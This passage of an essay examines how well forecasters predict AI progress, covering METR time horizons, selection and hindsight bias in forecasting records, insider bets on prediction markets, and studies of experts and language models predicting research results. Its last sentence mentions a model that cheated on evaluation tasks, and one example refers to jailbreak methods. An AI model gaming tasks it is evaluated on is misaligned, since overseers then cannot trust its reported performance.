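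METR changed the test again in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Horizons measured on the new tasks won't be strictly comparable with those people forecast in January or April, though Cotra had said she expected the tasks to change and wouldn't worry much about it.

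A low forecast of METR's horizon may also be a better guide to ordinary work than a high one. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can manage with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times the length AI could manage inside OpenAI and 41 times the length inside Google. This doesn't count against Cotra's forecast, which she limited to the kind of task in METR's suite. The gap is a bigger problem for *AI 2027*, which describes AI doing real research inside a company. By Naam's calculation, its original time horizons were more than 110 times too long for both companies.

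## How much of the close readers' success is selection, inside information or hindsight?

Some close readers made forecasts that now look impressive, such as Brundage's prediction of big progress on Go. But many people post predictions about AI, and we mostly hear about the ones who were right. Some of these successful forecasters may also have known things that weren't in any paper, or may remember their old views as clearer than they were.

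### How many guessers would look skilled?

Suppose 100 people each forecast ten yes-or-no milestones by flipping a coin. Each person has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sets of answers. Of these, 45 have exactly eight right, 10 have nine right and 1 has all ten right, so the chance of getting at least eight right is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 56/1,024 ≈ 5.5%

So five or six of the 100 will look skilled, and there is a 9% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. With 1,000 guessers, that chance rises to 62%.

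Now suppose that ten of the 100 are skilled and get each milestone right 70% of the time. On average, about four of them will get at least eight right, and so will about five of the 90 guessers. Someone with such a score therefore has a 44% chance of being skilled, up from 10% before the forecasts. A good record is evidence of skill, but luck is still the more likely explanation. If everyone forecasts ten more milestones, about 84% of the people who get at least eight right both times will be skilled.

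The Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters, ran for several years, so it could check whether its best forecasters had just been lucky. The top 2% each year were named superforecasters, and they typically stayed in the top 2%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If they had only been lucky, nearly all of them would have fallen back towards the average. Very few close readers of AI research have been tested repeatedly like this.

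Recording a complete series of forecasts in advance solves part of the problem, because the failures count too. Someone who guesses 20 coin flips and later mentions only the correct guesses will report, on average, ten successes and no failures. Brundage's full list for 2017, which includes his misses, is therefore better evidence about his skill than his forecast about Go.

Even if 100 people each publish a complete series of forecasts, the highest score will overstate that person's skill if we pick the winner afterwards. We can avoid this by including everyone, as Epoch AI did with the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, or by choosing the forecaster before the results come in.

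Programs that try to spot important research early have the same weakness. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes one called AUGUR, which looks for faster collaboration between existing research topics. For 21 breakthroughs linked to major prizes, the signal appeared on average more than five years before the papers that announced them. But the test used breakthroughs that had already won their prizes, so it doesn't show how often the signal appeared without a breakthrough following. Small, Boyack and Klavans took more of a risk by publishing a list of ten research communities that they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018. They said they would score the list once they had data through 2021, but *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* reports no trace of that scoring.

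### Choosing the surprises afterwards

People choose both the forecasters and the milestones in hindsight. Image recognition in 2012, Go, protein structure and the Mathematical Olympiad are famous partly because they surprised people, and AI reached all four. Someone who always expected fast progress would look right about each one, while a careful forecaster would look too cautious.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then tested each change. Five models predicted each new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions and the results shared about half of their variation (R² = 0.49).

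Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimated large changes. For changes that improved the score by 2 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of results), Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Even an unbiased forecaster would underestimate the largest changes, because they usually result partly from causes that nobody could see beforehand, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the models were too cautious.

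The paper fits a line to the predictions as a function of the actual results. For an unbiased forecaster, the slope of that line equals R². Opus 5.5's R² was 0.49, but its slope was 0.61. Dividing 0.49 by 0.61 gives the slope in the other direction, so when the model predicted an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8. Its predictions were slightly too extreme, even though they look small beside the biggest results.

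We should therefore expect most forecasts from before AlphaGo or AlphaFold2 to have been too low, even if the forecasters did nothing wrong. The forecasts for MATH and MMLU are much better evidence that people underestimated AI, because Steinhardt picked those benchmarks in 2021, before anyone knew their scores would jump.

### What insiders knew

The forecaster who skipped the MMLU question in two tournaments explained in the comments on Steinhardt's post that he already knew GPT-4's score. One reply said that insider trading is "highly encouraged" in a prediction market, since the point is to get accurate forecasts. Another strongly disagreed, arguing that employees and outside testers have a duty to keep such results secret and that a forecast can reveal them. On this view, insider trading wrongs the company that shared the secret, not the other traders.

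I think the forecaster was right to stay out, even apart from his promise. An insider's forecast would be useful to a government that only wants to know next year's score, but it can't show whether reading papers helps, and it does harm if nobody knows where it came from. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was so far off that an insider who entered GPT-4's real score without disclosing its source would have looked like an exceptionally good reader of the literature.

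Some bettors may have used inside information. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Gizmodo, citing data from Unusual Whales, describes a larger case in which bettors used 13 new wallets to bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser. All 13 were opened within 40 hours of the launch. (A wallet is an account for digital money, and one person can hold several.) Neither pattern proves that the money came from insiders, since bettors could also have acted on rumours.

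In 2026 US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading after he won over $1 million on Polymarket, allegedly by using company data (Hively, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*, 2026). Semafor asked more than 100 businesses, including banks and law firms, and found that few had explicit rules about such bets (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026).

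Many of the suspicious bets were about release dates, which employees may know exactly and papers rarely mention. For capability milestones, laboratory staff may have seen unpublished scores. They may also know which projects have the most computing power, which methods have already failed and whether the company plans to enter a contest. No outsider could learn these things by reading. Staff can still be wrong, because they mostly know about their own company and may not know what another team there is doing. The Olympiad gold medal surprised many researchers at OpenAI itself.

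Some close readers can answer the suspicion that they had inside information by pointing to their reasoning. Steinhardt calculated that a model could reach 74.2% on MMLU using only two published sets of scores and some arithmetic, and he posted the calculation before the result. Brundage named the preprint behind his Go forecast, though only two years later. Both forecasts could be made without a leak. A correct forecast given without reasons is harder to defend, particularly if the forecaster had friends at the company.

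### Experts and generalists in other fields

If knowing a subject well makes people better at forecasting it, specialists in other fields should also do better than good generalists. Many people believe the generalists do better, partly because of a claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 30%.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb, found surprisingly few studies that compared the two groups. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better.

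The 30% figure comes from a comparison by Goldstein and colleagues between the Good Judgment Project and a prediction market for intelligence analysts. The project got its best result by giving more weight to forecasters with good records and relevant expertise, then moving the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. The analysts' figure was just the price in a market that apparently had little trading. When the project's forecasters also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

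The 30% is partly due to the difference between two methods of combining forecasts. The researchers also picked the best-performing method after seeing the results of about twenty, although several others came within 2% of it.

The comparison also didn't test superforecasters on their own. A commenter pointed out that the forecasts came from thousands of ordinary participants and only a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin at first defended their wording, then corrected it after a representative of Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Another commenter doubted that the analysts were experts on the questions they were forecasting, since a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. They also cited research showing that people give secret information more weight than public information,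 so access to secrets may sometimes have made the analysts' forecasts worse.

A later review from IFP, an American think tank, concludes that the top forecasters seem to forecast slightly better than domain experts, but it also relies on only a few studies. None of this is strong evidence against close readers, and very little of it concerns technology.

Leech and Yagudin thought expertise might help a lot in machine learning, because forecasters have to understand how models improve with size to predict what they will do next. They suggested looking for good machine-learning researchers who are excited about forecasting, but were only 40% confident in this conclusion. The AI results of the 2022 tournament, which began three months later, fit their suggestion, since the AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four outcomes.

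### Can researchers predict research results?

A close reader's advantage might come from judging which new ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judgment by taking pairs of methods that the same conference paper had compared, removing the results and asking which method had won on more benchmarks. Both methods might, for example, be ways to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules.

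Twenty-five researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs. Most had published on their topic. A version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and able to search for earlier papers, judged the same 45.

| Who judged the 45 pairs | Accuracy | Coin flips would get |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% | 50% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% | about 69% |
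| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 64.4% | 50% |

The 60% is no evidence that some of the experts could predict results, though Wen and colleagues describe it as a ceiling for human performance. It has the same selection problem, because they chose the best expert on each topic using the same answers they then scored. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five coin flippers would average 69%. The experts agreed with one another somewhat more than coin flippers would, so their best scores should stand out less.

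The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, whereas Steinhardt and his group spent an hour on their benchmark forecasts. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset. The sample is also small enough that someone flipping coins would at least match the model's 64.4% about 4% of the time.

The model's 77% score on the full test set of 1,585 pairs is more convincing. Each pair included at least one method published after the model's training data ended, so older research must have contained useful clues that the experts missed or didn't have time to use. Reading beyond the abstracts also helped. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got 42.0% on a sample of 600 pairs. Adding abstracts of related papers lowered this to 38.8%, while adding summaries of the full papers raised it to 53.0%. (An answer counted only if the model gave the same one with the methods in either order,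 so these scores can fall below 50%.) On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the fine-tuned model got 63.6%. Coin flips would score at least that well about 8% of the time.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar 77.1% from a much smaller model, compared with 61.1% from GPT-5. Hindsight may have helped, because the training and test sets covered the same years, so the model could have learned from papers published after the ideas it was judging. On results from 2024 onwards in other fields, none of their trained models reached 50%, though GPT-5 also did worse there. They didn't test any people.

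People did much better in a different kind of test. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues gave participants evidence from before each of 100 AI advances. The participants were right 73% of the time about whether a stated advance would happen, and 67% of the time when picking the method behind an advance from four options. With the same evidence, GPT-4o scored 52.5% and 40%.

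This is the best experimental support for close reading. A serious weakness is that many of the advances had already happened when the participants answered. They were supposed to skip any they recognised, but someone can half-remember a result without recognising it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out. GPT-4o's training ended in October 2023, before all of the advances, so it couldn't have learned the results in training.

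### Do experts know when they can predict?

A forecaster who is usually wrong can still be useful if they know when they are likely to be right. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts got only about 20% right overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. AI models got about 20% right whatever rating they gave.

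If this also holds for AI research, it would give close readers a legitimate advantage over surveys. A blogger can write about only the few questions where the evidence seems clear, while the big surveys assigned each researcher tasks at random. Provided that the blogger chose the questions before the results came in, a good record would be a reason to trust the forecasts the blogger volunteers, but not to expect the same accuracy on questions we choose.

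Experts don't always know when their predictions are right. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports an experiment with 15 people who had spent at least two years running A/B tests, which show users different versions of a page to measure which works better. They predicted the outcomes of 50 real tests and got 48.5% right. Their most confident answers were about as accurate, at 49.3%. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right, because they mostly shared the same mistaken ideas about what works. Close readers of AI research also read the same papers and talk to each other, so agreement among them may be weak evidence too.

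Even a perfect forecaster couldn't predict every experiment exactly, because training the same program twice gives slightly different results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, and reran 24 experiments nine times each to measure this random variation. Using the previous score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale. A forecaster who knew the true average result of every experiment would still have an error of at least 0.211, about a third as large. The models' error was roughly halfway between the two.

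Experts did poorly in some of these tests, but close readers may still be able to forecast milestones, because a milestone doesn't usually depend on one particular idea. Suppose ten groups try different methods, each with an independent 20% chance of success. Even if nobody can tell which will work, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Steinhardt reasoned this way in his MATH forecast, listing several possible improvements and assuming that only some would happen. The chance of at least one success is lower when the methods share a weakness, as they often do.

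### When papers should help

Reading papers should help most with forecasts about a year ahead, when many of the methods that will decide the result already exist. It should also help when there is a series of scores to extend, or when two published methods both work but nobody has combined them yet. The MMLU forecast had both a series of scores and two uncombined methods to draw on. The 2014 Go preprint also pointed to two methods that could be combined.

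Older papers still lack most of the information a forecaster would want. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to date advances that came after its training ended. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score rose by 0.07 when it could search material from before its training cutoff, and by another 0.44 when it could search everything, including reports of the advances themselves. The older material therefore provided only about a seventh of the total gain. Models also tended to predict dates that were too late. In April 2026, the record on the OSWorld-Verified computer-use benchmark was 79.6%, and every model they asked predicted that reaching 83% would take longer than it did. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May.

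Papers can't reveal a jump that depends on unpublished work. Before AlphaFold2, a reader could see most of the ingredients but not how well DeepMind had made them work together. In that position, a close reader can at best allow for a jump without knowing its cause, for instance by checking how often records on similar benchmarks have risen suddenly. Lifland concluded after Minerva that he should have done more of this. A superforecaster with little technical knowledge could do it just as well, because it depends on a habit of looking at past forecasts and results.

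Technical reading is also little help when the outcome depends on the wording of a question, as in the Olympiad market that required an open-source winner. Forecasters can guard against this by reading the rules carefully, but sometimes the rules are unclear. For example, Cotra could not have learned from any paper available in January how to count the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol later cheated.
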